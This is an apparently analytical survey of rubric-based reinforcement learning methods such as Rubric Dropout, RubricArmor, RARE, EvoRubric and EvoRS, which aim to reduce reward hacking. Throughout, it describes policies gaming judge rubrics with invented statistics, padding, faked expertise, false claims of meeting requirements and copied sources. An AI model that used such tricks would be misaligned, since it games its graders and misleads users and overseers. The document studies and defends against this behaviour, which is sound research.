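In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by removing a random share of its criteria at each training step. They score all the answers to a query on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Criterion dropout is meant to make rewards that depend on a single criterion unreliable. Suppose two answers each beat a third by 4 points, one on a single criterion worth 4 points and the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second's is 1. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow the learning of narrow tricks more than broad improvement. Yang and colleagues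 present this as an intuition that their experiments don't prove.

They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, on test questions with different rubrics. The table gives the reference judge's scores in percent:

| Policy and subject | No dropout, best | No dropout, steps 400–600 | Half dropped, best | Half dropped, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
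| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have produced a better policy than training to the end with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is or might miss it.

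Some of the gains may also be noise. Only the 4B medical setting had repeated runs, and a second run there with half the criteria dropped scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain in science at 8B is less likely to be noise.

Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria generally worked well. At 60%, the 8B medical policy did slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one can keep rewarding a trick after another has been dropped. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six main comparisons. However, the 4B medical setting was repeated, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

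### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults before training begins. In one of its examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method uses language models to attack and repair each rubric. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the criteria. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that it preserves the other valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three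 in a row bring no change.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, accuracy at picking the better answer averaged 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the original rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria, since the average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, far fewer than in the 30-item rubric for a short sales email.

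The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 real chatbot queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. Qwen3-4B's rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best competing rubrics. On HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training, RubricArmor had the highest average for all three policies.

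Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. It is rather weak, because their settings imply only about 47 training updates. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini described above, scores from outside judges peaked after 200 steps or more. The experiment shows that policies learn better from repaired rubrics early in training, but a policy trained for longer might find faults that the attacker missed. The quality judge's mistakes can also end up in the repaired rubric.

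### What a better judge can't fix

A better judge reduces the first failure, as the lower exploitation rates with GPT-OSS-120B show. Only better criteria can fix the second, because even a judge that applies every criterion perfectly has no grounds to deduct marks for a fault the rubric does not cover.

How a program combines the criteria also matters, because a weighted sum lets easy points offset a decisive mistake, as in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a rule that groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria without changing the wording of any criterion. Having the judge give one score for the whole list, which also worked better for Gunjal and colleagues, recovered nearly 40%.

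The paper's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition that cancels credit for that requirement, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and slightly improved coverage of the case-specific criteria. The untrained model had scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so most of the drop in score remained.

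## Rewriting the criteria while the policy trains

Anyone who repairs a rubric before training has to guess how the policy will exploit it. During training, the policy's latest answers show which criteria it consistently meets and which faults it has developed. Several methods therefore have a language model read those answers and revise the criteria as the policy changes.

### The common loop

The methods differ in detail, but most of them repeat these steps for each query:

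1. The policy writes a group of answers.
2. A judge scores the answers against the current rubric.
3. A writer model looks for differences in quality that the rubric misses, or a program finds criteria that no longer separate the answers.
4. The writer proposes new criteria, and a filter removes duplicates, invalid demands and criteria that every answer meets.
5. The judge scores the same answers on the new criteria.
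6. GRPO updates the policy with the revised scores, and the system may keep the new criteria for its next visit to the query.

A rubric for a tenant's letter might give 5 points for the right deadline, 3 for naming a next step and 2 for not insulting the landlord. Late in training, all four sampled letters earn 10 out of 10, so the policy learns nothing from them. Only two of the letters state how much the landlord owes, so the writer model replaces the criterion about a next step with one that gives 3 points for stating the amount. The rewards become 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1.

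When answers tie on every other criterion, GRPO's rescaling lets one new criterion determine the whole update, however small its weight. A bad criterion can do the same. If two of the letters happened to thank the landlord, a criterion that rewards thanks would also make the rewards differ. Razin and colleagues showed that policies learn faster when rewards vary, but the higher rewards have to go to the better answers.

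### Finding what the rubric misses

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from human-written rubrics and add criteria during training. In their example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The researchers consider this a merit, but it is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Another answer adds a remark about solubility in acid, which they consider padding. Both answers get full marks. A new criterion could separate them, but it could also reward the false claim.

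For each query, the current policy writes eight answers and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. It is instructed to base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria.

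Rezaei and colleagues justify adding criteria with a bound on the error in the policy's update. Let $g_U$ be the gradient under a complete rubric, $g_R$ the gradient under the written one, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\big]}\;\|w_I\|_1.$$

If the rubric lacks two criteria with weights of 5 and 3, the last factor is 8. Adding the criterion with weight 5 cuts it to 3. This assumes that the added criterion belongs in the complete rubric and has the right weight. A criterion that rewards a false claim about limewater would add an error that the bound doesn't cover.

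The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers to held-out general prompts against human-written rubrics, and the other columns give win rates on public chat benchmarks:

| Criteria used in training | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
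| Written by o3-mini from the query | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (initial model as control) | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs (previous step as control) | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

On AlpacaEval, the best policy beat the one trained on human-written rubrics by 8.6 points, but correcting for length reduces this lead to 2.4 points. In a separate run on expert science prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% with the fixed rubrics to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

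The row for single answers is a partial control, because o3-mini also wrote those criteria but saw only answers from the initial model. This condition did about as well on the held-out rubrics and clearly worse on the chat benchmarks. However, comparing pairs may help whether or not the answers come from the current policy. Shen and colleagues found that a fixed rubric is much better when its writer sees sample answers. A fairer control would have o3-mini write criteria by comparing pairs of answers from the initial model, then keep those criteria fixed during training.

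The runs also used different amounts of compute. For each query, online elicitation needs eight extra answers, eight comparisons and a merging step, and it gives the judge nearly twice as many criteria to check on general prompts.

### Adding what the policy discovers

A rubric writer can only require facts available to it. This limit matters most for deep research, in which the policy searches the web and scientific papers before writing a long report with citations. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the rubric writer access to search results too. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads web pages about each query and writes a set of permanent criteria. At every training step, it also reads the policy's latest reports and the material the policy found, then proposes one to five more criteria.

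The new criteria can reward useful knowledge that one report contains and others lack. They can also penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The evolving criteria penalised the code, and it became less common.

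To limit the length of the list, a program removes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same. It then keeps the remaining criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviation. This favours criteria that separate the reports, but scores can also vary widely because the judge applies a criterion inconsistently. And once no sampled report copies its sources, the program removes the criterion against copying until GPT-4.1 generates it again.

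Search made the criteria more specific. A language model judged that 52% of the evolving criteria named something definite that a report should contain, compared with 22% of criteria written without search. The figure was 56% for the permanent search-based criteria, so the policy's discoveries didn't make the rubric more specific overall.

The 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 53.9 on four long-form benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 65.6 after. Language models graded the reports using rubrics that people had written or checked. Most of the improvement didn't come from revising the criteria. When Shao and colleagues kept only the permanent criteria, the average on three of the benchmarks fell by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued.

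This is a fairly good control, because GPT-4.1 wrote both sets of criteria and could use search for both. But the evolving version also had more material to read and more attempts at writing the criteria. It requires a GPT-4.1 call for each query at every step, in addition to a final training run that took 27,000 GPU-hours.

The writer doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. After 1,000 steps, policies averaged 59.6 with the GPT models as writer and judge, and 58.3 with Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, in both roles.

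Shao and colleagues warn that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always produce the best policies, though reward and policy quality usually rose together within a run. They suspect that the policies partly learned the training judge's preferences.

### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

Adding and ranking criteria can remove ones that are still useful. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) change the rubric as little as possible. A criterion can be replaced only when all eight sampled answers get full marks on it, and GPT-5.4 replaces at most three at a time. Criteria that every answer fails stay in the rubric, since they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

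Each replacement keeps the old criterion's maximum score. If $U$ is the set of replaced criteria, $s_{ij}$ the score of answer $i$ on retained criterion $j$, $s'_{ij}$ its score on a replacement, and $m_j$ the maximum, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in U} s'_{ij} + \sum_{j \notin U} s_{ij}}{\sum_j m_j}.$$

The policy in this study writes video scripts from short creative requests. In one case, eight scripts about a ghost all got full marks for including the elements the user wanted. GPT-5.4 replaced that criterion with one about whether the story explains its own events. One script kept full marks because its final reveal accounts for the earlier clues. Another got zero because its ghost turns out to be a fear of failure, which leaves the supernatural events unexplained.

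The researchers trained Qwen3-4B policies with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge. GPT-5.4 then graded scripts for 596 new requests on twelve fixed measures:

| Training | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| One fixed rubric for each query | 72.0 |
| One fixed rubric for each type of video | 72.8 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| RARE, with replacements that reward merits | 74.0 |
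| RARE, with a mixture of replacements | 74.6 |
| RARE, with replacements that penalise flaws | 75.8 |

Replacing criteria with checks for flaws scored 3.8 points higher than keeping each query's rubric fixed, averaged over four training runs. The control is unusually good because GPT-5.4 also wrote the fixed rubrics, after comparing eight scripts from the initial policy, and both versions began with the same criteria. The evolving version never had more criteria at one time than the fixed one, but GPT-5.4 had many more attempts at writing them. The evolving version also needed 7.8% more calls to the judge and the writer.

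GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and graded the final scripts, so the policy may have learned to write scripts that GPT-5.4 in particular scores highly. But people also preferred RARE's scripts. When five doctoral students compared 60 pairs, the majority favoured RARE in 38 and the fixed rubrics in 13, and the other nine were tied or undecided. In smaller tests on other kinds of writing, RARE scored slightly higher than fixed rubrics, with 4.26 against 4.15 on a five-point scale and 8.34 against 8.26 on a ten-point scale.

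The adapted DR Tulu method did worse than a fixed rubric. This is only weak evidence against the original method, which relied on search results that scriptwriting doesn't need. But it shows that revising criteria during training can produce a worse policy than keeping them fixed.

About 22% of the revisions meant to replace saturated criteria failed to restore any difference between the scripts, and roughly a quarter of the useful flaw criteria that reappeared later had become saturated too. With four sampled scripts instead of eight, 13% of the apparent cases of saturation would have been false alarms.

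A policy might also forget a requirement once nothing rewards it. Tian and colleagues tested this by scoring new scripts from the end of training on the criteria they had removed, and 90.4% of the scripts still got full marks. For about a third of the revisions, though, at least one script in eight did not get full marks. Some decline is expected, because the researchers removed each criterion when every script happened to meet it.

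### Training the policy to write its own rubrics

In these methods, the model that writes the criteria never learns which of them helped. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to answer queries and to write the criteria. For each query, the model writes eight answers, then uses them to write four rubrics, each a set of criteria. The answers and the rubrics receive separate rewards, and GRPO uses both to update the same weights.

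No answer key exists for a rubric, so the reward combines three substitutes. For rubric set $m$, leaving out a small penalty for uneven use of weights, it is

$$R_m = \tilde\rho_m + r_{\text{meta}} + r_{\text{disc}} - p_{\text{num}} - p_{\text{len}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{meta}}$ is the share of criteria that a verifier accepts as valid, $r_{\text{disc}}$ is the share of those valid criteria that separate the answers, and $\tilde\rho_m$ measures how well the set's scores correlate with those from the other sets. The program multiplies $r_{\text{disc}}$ and $\tilde\rho_m$ by $r_{\text{meta}}$ and counts a negative correlation as zero. The last two terms penalise too many criteria and too much text.

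Suppose a set has five criteria and the verifier accepts four, three of which distinguish between the answers. If the set's correlation with the other sets is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 1.8 before any penalties. The criteria from the set that agrees best with the others go into a memory for that query, which holds up to ten criteria.

A model in this position could write easy criteria and give itself high scores. The reward for rubrics discourages this because it depends on whether the criteria distinguish between the answers, not on how high the answers score. Guan and colleagues also keep three parts of the system fixed. The verifier is a frozen copy of the model from before training, a frozen GPT-OSS-120B scores the answers, and a set of base criteria always counts towards the reward.

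These safeguards can miss a bias shared by all four rubric sets, since they come from the same model. If the model became biased toward warm closing lines, all four sets could reward them, and the criterion would also separate the answers. Only the verifier and the base criteria would then counter the bias. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

Three annotators checked the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts at the end of training and found that 5.1% were invalid with the verifier, compared with 39.1% without it. The policy trained without the verifier scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark, below the untrained model's 49.3. Even with the verifier, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% after the first pass through the data to 5.1% after the fourth.

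Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded policies on five benchmarks of medicine, writing and science:

| Training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Rubrics updated by a separate frozen model of the same size | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

The untrained version of the same model wrote the fixed rubrics, so they don't benefit from a stronger model. However, EvoRubric does more work per query because it also writes, verifies and applies four new rubric sets.

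Human comparisons were less decisive. On 50 medical prompts, annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers 42% of the time and those of the policy with the separate frozen writer 28% of the time. EvoRubric's answers were more concise and relevant, but annotators more often judged the other policy's answers complete.

### Training the rubric writer only when rewards saturate

Training on rubrics at every step may waste effort when the current rubrics still work. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, which is unrelated to RARE. A single Qwen3-8B model alternates between phases of learning to answer and learning to write rubrics. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge provides the scores throughout.

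When a group of answers gets nearly equal scores, a program checks whether the answers are nearly the same. If they are, it discards the group. If they differ, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for later. The policy learns only from the remaining groups. When too many groups have uniformly high scores for some time, the system switches to training the rubric writer, and it returns to training the policy when the rubric writer stops improving.

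The writer sees only the query. Let $y^+$ be the stored answer that scored higher under the old rubric, $y^-$ the one that scored lower, and $m_{\text{old}}$ the old gap between them. If $J(x,y;R)$ is the judge's score under a new rubric $R$, the writer's reward is

$$S(R) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{J(x,y^+;R)-J(x,y^-;R)}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

If the old gap was 0.10 and a new rubric produces scores of 0.90 and 0.82, a gap of 0.08, the rubric's reward is 0.8. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't increase the reward, which removes the obvious incentive for flattery. The policy can't change the stored answers either.

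But the old rubric determines which answer should score higher. If it scored a letter with an invented deadline higher, the rubric writer is rewarded when its new rubric does the same. Because of the clipping, a new rubric also earns full reward for merely reproducing an old gap of 0.05 or more, even though the system stored the pair because the old rubric had separated that group poorly.

On eight tests that programs or answer keys can grade, the RACE policy averaged 73.0. Policies trained on fixed rubrics averaged 70.1 when the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and 71.0 when GPT-4.1 did. EvoLM, which switches every 50 steps between training on answers and training on rubrics, reached 71.3. Chen and colleagues took the baseline results from earlier reports, so small differences are harder to trust.

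Two tests, one of programming and one of mixed reasoning, account for about two-thirds of the gain over Qwen3-8B's fixed rubrics. None of the eight tests measures how well the model answers general queries. Some of the benefit may also come from leaving out groups with nearly tied scores, rather than from better criteria. When the policy learned from every group, the average fell to 70.8, perhaps because GRPO magnifies the noise in nearly tied groups.

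All the policies had 500 updates, but RACE also had 200 rubric updates, each of which requires twice as many judge scores as a policy update. It therefore needed about 80% more judge scores than a fixed-rubric run. Saturation also remained, with about a quarter of the groups still having identical scores, nearly always because every answer had scored at least 0.8.

### Criteria beyond the policy's reach

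A policy learns nothing from a new criterion if no sampled answer meets it. HarnessRL (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the choice of training tasks and the guidance the policy gets while answering, as well as the criteria. If every answer to a query fails a criterion, the system can add a hint or an example to the prompt, then withdraw it as the policy improves. It samples mastered tasks less often and rewrites criteria that reward the wrong answers. Before accepting new guidance or a rewritten criterion, it measures the effect on the current policy. Wang and colleagues warn that tightening a rubric without offering guidance can make its criteria too hard for the policy to meet. When they adapted only the criteria, 13.2% of answer pairs were tied at a low score at the end of training, compared with 12.0% under fixed rubrics. They trained Qwen3.5 policies with 4 and 9 billion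 parameters and tested them on five outside benchmarks, four of which don't use a language model as judge. The average scores were 43.9 and 51.4 with fixed rubrics, and 49.8 and 57.3 with HarnessRL. Each HarnessRL step took 1.6 times as much computing time, but the smaller policy kept its lead of about 6 points when both runs had the same computing time. The fixed rubrics came from public datasets, so the comparison doesn't control for the strength of the rubric writers.

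### Better criteria or timelier ones

These gains could come from adapting the criteria to the policy's current behavior, or from giving a language model more answers to read and more chances to write a good rubric. In the second case, the final rubric might have worked just as well if it had been used from the start.

| Method | Policy size | Gain over fixed rubrics | Equally strong writer for the fixed rubrics? | Equal compute? |
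|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online elicitation | 7B | 2.4 to 3.5 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval | People wrote them | No |
| DR Tulu | 8B | Up to 2 points | Yes | No, extra writer calls |
| RARE | 4B | 3.8 points | Yes | Nearly, 7.8% more calls |
| EvoRubric | 8B and 14B | 3.4 and 2.1 points | Yes, before training | No |
| RACE | 8B | 2.9 points | Yes, before training | No, 200 extra updates |
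| HarnessRL | 4B and 9B | 5.9 points for both | Not matched | Yes, in a separate test of the 4B policy |

The points come from different tests, so their sizes aren't comparable.

The EvoRubric experiments come closest to separating the two causes. These are the 8B policy's scores on HealthBench:

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Fixed, written by the untrained model | 38.9 |
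| Fixed, written by experts | 41.8 |
| Updated by a frozen model of the same size | 39.5 |
| Updated by GPT-4.1 | 42.3 |
| Updated by EvoRubric, without directly training the rubric writer | 41.6 |
| Updated by EvoRubric | 45.1 |

Letting a writer of the same strength read the policy's current answers added only 0.6 points, while having experts write the fixed criteria added 2.9. Replacing the frozen writer with GPT-4.1, at about $186 per run, added 2.7. The quality of the writer therefore mattered more than timing alone. EvoRubric's further gain required training the writer. A writer that learns from the policy's changing answers may write better criteria and keep them up to date.

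Wang and colleagues retested EvoRubric on their own five benchmarks. It beat fixed rubrics by 2.3 points with the 4B policy and 2.1 with the 9B policy, which supports the original finding of a modest gain.

Rubrics can also improve without any answers from the policy in training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) revises each rubric by testing it on synthetic pairs of answers, and training with the revised rubrics produced better policies. RubricArmor repairs rubrics before training and had a similar effect.

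The best evidence on timing comes from RARE, because its fixed rubrics had the same writer and starting criteria as its revised ones. Tian and colleagues also ran a closer test with rubrics shared by all queries for one type of video. They continued training two copies of a partly trained policy, one with the original rubric and one with the first revision. After 20 steps, the copy with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.8 points.

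Even this doesn't show that the revision came at the right moment, because the same criteria might have helped from the first step. To test this directly, researchers could save the final criteria from an adaptive run, freeze them, and train a new policy on them from the beginning. If the new policy did as well as the original, developers could write better rubrics once instead of revising them during every run.

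## Revising the whole scoring procedure during training

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of the same name. Like a rubric method, it can change what the judge looks for, but it can also change how the judge's findings become scores and how several scores become one reward.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Suppose a tenant wants a letter about damp, and the policy writes a polished one that cites invented statistics. The judge gives it 0.8 on each of six criteria, and gives a plainer but honest letter 0.65 on each. A developer notices the invented figures and adds a seventh criterion, which requires evidence for every number. The polished letter gets 0.1 on it and the honest letter gets 0.9. The averages are now 0.70 and 0.69, so the polished letter still scores higher. If the scoring program instead multiplies the original six-criterion average by 0.4 whenever a letter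 contains invented evidence, the polished letter falls to 0.32 and the honest one stays at 0.65.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real answers. They scored 20 answers that faked expertise, for example with made-up figures, under several scoring rules. The average score was 0.71 when the judge graded each criterion on a continuous scale and 0.96 when it worked through a checklist, but only 0.42 when it deducted points for flaws. Checklist items mostly cover whether something is present, so an invented statistic can satisfy them.

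The scoring rules also lose their usefulness at different rates. Over 120 steps of training on fixed rubrics, the share of answer groups with identical checklist scores rose from 19% to 53%. With continuous scoring of the same answers, the share fell from 50% to 34%. A developer who saw only the tied checklist scores might rewrite the criteria when changing the scoring rule would have been enough.

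### The revision cycle

EvoRS stores the reward as a graph with at most ten nodes. The judge scores the answer in some nodes, and a program combines the scores in others by adding or multiplying them. Training starts with a single node that averages the scores on one general rubric.

Every five training steps, an agent built on GPT-5.4, called the designer, reads recent answers and the score each node gave them. It looks for tricks that earn high scores, faults the reward misses, and groups of answers that get nearly the same score. If it finds a problem, it proposes several limited revisions. A program then runs the current system and every proposal on the same answers. By default, these answers come from 12 queries chosen to include low-scoring, high-scoring, widely varying and random groups.

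The program discards proposals that fail to run or that produce scores too close together. From the rest, EvoRS adopts the one that best corrects the problem without disturbing the scores of good answers. It keeps the current system if no proposal improves on it. The designer never scores answers for training, so the scoring method stays the same between revisions.

In the writing experiment, EvoRS made ten revisions at its first 14 opportunities. At step 5 it added criteria written for each query. At step 15 it added a guard node, which detects leftover template text, padding and unsupported precision. The reward became

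$$r = h_{\text{base}} \cdot h_{\text{guard}}, \qquad 0 \le h_{\text{guard}} \le 1,$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ is the weighted score for quality. The guard can lower this score but never raise it. At step 50 the designer proposed a harsher penalty for padding, but the replay showed that it would shrink the differences between answers to the same query, so EvoRS kept the existing rule.

A replay can only test a revision on answers the policy has already written, so if the revision opens a new loophole, nobody will find out until the policy has trained with the revision for a while.

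### Results in writing and roleplay

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B policies with GRPO for 120 steps, using Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. They compared EvoRS with four other methods, using the same data and training settings. The first used one fixed rubric for the whole task, the one EvoRS started from. The second used fixed rubrics for each query, as in Rubrics as Rewards. The other two were versions of DR Tulu's evolving rubrics and the Open Rubric System.

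Three outside judges, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, graded the finished policies on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, and CoSER, in which the policy plays characters in long conversations. The hack rate is the percentage of written answers, or of turns in a roleplay, that contain a trick from a fixed list:

| Reward | Writing score | Writing hack rate | Roleplay score | Roleplay hack rate |
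|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each query | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Open Rubric System | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

On writing prompts, EvoRS leads the best rival by less than half a point. Its answers scored higher than that rival's on 502 prompts and lower on 463, with 29 ties. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The measured gain from training also depends on the judge. EvoRS scored about 3 points above the untrained policy when DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GLM-5.2 was the judge, but only 0.2 points above it when GPT-5.6-Terra was.

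The roleplay result is much stronger. EvoRS beat the untrained policy in 139 of 194 conversations and the policy trained on query-specific rubrics in 145. When the researchers resampled the conversations, the 95% intervals for both differences were above zero. These intervals account for the choice of test conversations but not for variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

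The best evidence that doesn't depend on a language model is the share of repeated sentences. They made up 7.0% of the untrained policy's conversations, between 10.9% and 23.1% of the rivals', and only 1.1% of EvoRS's. The rivals' conversations were also longer and more often hit the length limit. A reader would probably notice these faults, though the paper reports no human comparison of the trained policies. CoSER deducts points for flaws, which may favour a method that learned to penalise them.

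The hack rates are not a fully independent test of EvoRS, because its training came to penalise much the same behaviour that the audit counted. Li and colleagues drew up the audit's list of tricks from the untrained policy's answers and didn't show it to the designer. For writing, the list covers fake expertise, claims to have met every requirement, and answers that pursue one visible quality at the expense of the task. The advice that the designer accumulated during training names almost the same three, though it may have found them independently, since they are conspicuous. The audit's labels seem fairly sound, since the majority verdict of human annotators matched one of the auditing models on 90% of 60 outputs.

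EvoRS raised the roleplay score of a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, from 64.5 to 66.4, a smaller gain than the 4B policy made. Training with fixed rubrics for each query lowered it to 62.0. With EvoRS, the larger policy's scores for how human the characters seemed and for story quality both fell, whereas all four parts of the score had risen for the 4B policy. EvoRS reached 65.7 when a different 8-billion-parameter judge provided the rewards. Nobody has tested the method on policies larger than 8B, or outside writing and roleplay.

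### Training on the final system from the start

To test whether the reward had to change during training, the researchers froze EvoRS's final reward system and used it to train a new policy from the first step. In a separate run, they let only the reward's criteria evolve.

| Reward | Writing score | Writing hack rate | Roleplay score | Roleplay hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric throughout | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
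| Final system throughout | 56.3 | 5.4 | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| Evolving criteria only | 56.6 | 6.0 | 61.2 | 6.5 |
| Evolving whole system | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

EvoRS doesn't seem to work simply by discovering a better reward. When its final system was frozen and used from the start of training, it was no better than the initial rubric for writing quality and only 0.7 points better for roleplay, where it left the policy slightly below its untrained score. Because the frozen system contained all of GPT-5.4's revisions, that model's skill as a designer can't explain why the evolving version scored 5.1 points higher in roleplay. That skill may explain part of EvoRS's lead over DR Tulu's method, in which the weaker Qwen3.5-27B updated the rubrics.

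This is the most direct evidence so far that the timing of revisions matters, but the reason is still unclear. An earlier system from the run might have worked better as a fixed reward than the last one, whose latest revisions dealt with the faults of one policy late in training. Differences between training runs may also explain some of the gap.

A further experiment could record the sequence of revisions and apply them to a new policy at the same points in training. If the new policy did as well as the original, the order of the revisions would matter, but the designer wouldn't need to watch each policy. Developers could then run the adaptive procedure once and reuse its schedule.

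The run that evolved only the criteria tests whether the scoring rules also needed to change. In roleplay, it gained only 0.2 points over the untrained policy, compared with 4.8 for EvoRS, which suggests that changing the scoring rules mattered a great deal. It is hard to tell which rule changes helped, because the one roleplay revision the paper describes in detail changed only criteria. The designer had noticed that long, polished replies scored well without moving the scene forward, so it rewrote the criteria to reward replies that actually respond to the latest turn. On writing tasks, evolving the criteria alone gave a slightly lower hack rate than evolving everything, so the evidence for changing the scoring rules comes mostly from roleplay.

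Replaying each proposal before adopting it also seems to help. When EvoRS no longer compared alternative revisions, the roleplay score fell by 3.2 points, though the writing score barely moved. When Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the tests of proposed changes from *HarnessRL*, the average on outside benchmarks fell from 49.8 to 45.9. By the end of training, 14.1% of the accepted rubric revisions undid a recent one, compared with 1.6% with the tests. HarnessRL also tests changes to the guidance given to the policy, so the loss isn't due to untested rubrics alone.

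### How a changing reward could act as a curriculum

A curriculum presents easier material before harder material, and a reward that becomes stricter as the policy improves could have the same effect. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different method from EvoRubric, is based on this idea. It points out that a demanding rubric can give every answer from an untrained policy a low score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

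Suppose all four letters in a group sampled early in training contain unfilled placeholders such as "[landlord's name]". A strict rule that scores any such letter zero would give all four the same score, so GRPO would make no update. The initial rubric would still reward the letter with the clearest request. Once the policy fills in the name about half the time, the strict rule begins to separate good letters from bad ones.

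The results only partly fit this account. In writing, the final system produced the lowest hack rate but no gain in quality over the initial rubric, which would be expected if strict penalties taught the policy to avoid faults before it had learned to write well. But only 7.7% of the untrained policy's answers contained one of the listed tricks, and 27.8% had a serious failure, such as leftover placeholders or the wrong kind of document. Most early groups would therefore have had some answers that escaped the penalties. In roleplay, the final system produced a higher hack rate than the evolving one, which a simple progression from lenient to strict doesn't explain.

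Another possibility is that a changing reward is harder to exploit because no trick works for long. A policy trained on the same rules for 120 steps has time to find their weaknesses, even if the rules are good. Under this explanation, the revisions wouldn't need to get stricter, but they would need to close the loopholes the policy was currently using. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from a curriculum effect.

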